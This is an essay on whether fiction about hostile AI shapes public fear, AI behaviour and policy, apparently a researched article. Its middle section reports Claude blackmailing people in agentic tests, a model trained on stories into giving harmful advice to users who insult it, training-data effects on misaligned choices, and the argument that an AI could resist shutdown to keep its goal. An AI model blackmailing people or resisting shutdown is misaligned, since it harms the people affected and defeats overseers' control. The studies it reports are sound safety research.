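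People also don't behave as if they expected to die. SmarterArticles points out that only about 300 people joined a London march in February 2026, which one of its organisers called the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety. The low turnout is reasonable evidence that the fear is shallow, or that people feel unable to do anything about it. SmarterArticles also notes that AI was missing from the worries Gallup measured in March 2026, but this is very weak evidence because respondents couldn't rate a worry they weren't asked about.

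### Films, headlines and distraction

There is little direct evidence on whether films cause any of this. *Scary Robots*, a 2019 study, examined how far the UK public accepted utopian and dystopian stories about AI. That can show what people believe, but not whether films made them believe it, because people who already find AI frightening may choose to watch frightening films about it. A better test would randomly assign people to watch *The Terminator* or an unrelated thriller, then question them again some weeks later.

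The timing of public concern also suggests that films are not its main cause. The share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026, according to the Pew Research Center (2026) and earlier surveys that SmarterArticles cites. *The Terminator* was available throughout that period, so it can't easily explain the rise. Chatbots, job losses and researchers' warnings are more likely causes, although decades of films may have prepared people to take those warnings seriously.

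The evidence about news is much better. Critics have long argued that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* disputes, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about distraction in three online experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

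Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the results. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much those outcomes would matter.

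The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, a modest but fairly consistent effect. Ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm did not fall. They rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment, perhaps because any bad news about AI makes people think worse of it generally. People considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they read.

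One result did suggest that existential headlines distract people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read these headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many, a few will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop was on the border of statistical significance. It did not appear in the third experiment, where the rating rose by 0.11, a change that was not statistically significant.

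The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines don't make people care less about present harms. They are weaker evidence about whether institutions get distracted, because the main measures were separate ratings. Participants could give every danger a high score, but a government with ten safety inspectors has to divide them among the dangers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the effect on institutions' agendas, funding and expertise as an open question. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds that attention to immediate concerns has held steady or even grown alongside talk of extinction. That is evidence against distraction, but attention to immediate harms might have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction.

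### Hostile AI in the training data

Stories about hostile AI could also affect how AI behaves. Language models learn from text that includes science fiction and research on how AI might betray people. Alex Turner warned in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* that a model trained to predict such text may become more likely to adopt bad goals. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes role-play as one possible mechanism. When a situation resembles a story about a scheming machine, the model may continue it the way such stories usually go.

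In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained four small models from scratch to test this. The first learned from ordinary web text, and the second from web text with most discussion of AI removed, including stories about villains such as HAL 9000. For the third, the researchers added invented documents about AIs behaving badly, and for the fourth, documents about AIs behaving well. These made up about 1% of the text. Each model then chose between two actions in thousands of situations, and the table shows how often it chose the bad one. Only the first set of questions had matching documents in the added text.

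| Training text | Questions that matched the added documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Discussion of AI therefore made these models choose worse actions, but adding more documents about hostile AI had little effect, and no effect in situations the documents didn't cover. Adding good examples helped far more than removing bad ones. The experiment can't isolate the effect of fiction, because the filter also removed news and safety research, and the added documents ranged from film summaries to academic papers.

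The effect of hostile text also changed once Tice and colleagues trained the models further to be helpful and safe. The model trained on extra documents about bad AIs then behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has learned to recognise it.

In March 2026, Tomek Korbak and colleagues tried the same kind of documents on a much more capable model, in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*. After they trained the model to reason, documents about good and bad AIs still made a small difference on multiple-choice questions like those of Tice and colleagues. The documents made no consistent difference in more realistic tests, where the model chatted with users or worked as an agent. On one test of concern for human well-being, the model that had read about bad AIs did better than the one that had read about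 good AIs. The researchers caution that they tried only one type of document and may not have used enough of it.

Anthropic has publicly blamed text about evil AI for Claude's blackmail, Euronews (2026) reports. But in the company's technical account, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) mostly blame gaps in Claude's safety training, which consisted largely of chats and did not prepare it to act as an agent. They think that in an unfamiliar situation, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about fictional AIs.

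Kutasov and colleagues have some evidence for this. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude, as if it were playing a different character. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, together with stories about admirable AIs, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. But they did not retrain the model without the science fiction, so they have shown that good stories can help but not that bad ones caused the problem. A small set of chats in which Claude advised people on ethical dilemmas worked even better, though these were not stories about AI.

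Even stories without machines can affect how a model behaves. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories about ordinary people. In 100 of them, a helpful character responded to an insult with subtly harmful advice. The trained model then gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which a user insulted it, and never when the user stayed polite. Models also picked up habits more readily from characters who resembled them, such as helpful ones. If this holds for published fiction, a story about a polite, helpful servant who turns on his master could be a worse influence than one about the Terminator, and filtering out stories about evil robots would not remove it.

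However, the influence of such documents can be fragile. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on many documents about a charter for running trading ships fairly, and it then put the charter ahead of profit 90% of the time. When they replaced 2% of the later training examples with ones that favoured profit, that rate fell to 13%, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation.

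People often tell the AI Futures Project to stop describing hostile AIs, because future systems could learn hostility from the descriptions. The project rejects this advice in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. Experiments mostly support its position, since the harm from hostile text looks small and developers can filter the text or add better examples. But the experiments don't address the main argument that AI might take over, which is that a system could resist shutdown because shutdown would keep it from its goal. Better examples wouldn't remove that motive, though they might help if a system resists shutdown because it is imitating a fictional AI like HAL.

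### What moved the politicians

Fiction has occasionally had a traceable effect on policy. According to Fred Kaplan's history *Dark Territory*, President Ronald Reagan saw *WarGames*, in which a teenager hacks a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war, and asked his top general whether it could happen. The general's answer was alarming, and in 1984 Reagan signed a directive on computer security. In 2023, shortly before signing an executive order on AI, President Joe Biden watched a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI. Bruce Reed, a White House aide, told the Associated Press that the film had given Biden more to worry about. Reed also said that Biden had seen faked images of himself and heard about cloned voices, so the film was one influence among several.

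There is no comparable evidence that robot-uprising stories shaped President Donald Trump's recent statements. Asked in Dallas on 11 September 2026 whether he was concerned about extinction, Trump said he was not and that he was worried about what would happen "if we don't win AI", according to SmarterArticles. Three days later he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. A hoax is a deliberate deception, so this is a different charge from saying that people got their fears from films. His stated reason for dismissing the danger was competition, mainly with China.

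His tone then softened. In October he announced a task force on superintelligence, and in early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the US far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that the US opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. The softening followed two months of warnings from AI researchers and disclosures of break-ins by AI agents, and polls showed the public was worried. Any of these could have influenced him. His position changed less than his tone, since he talked about China both before and after the shift.

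In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. The essay bases its concern on signs that frontier models are already escaping human constraints, rather than on stories like *The Terminator*.
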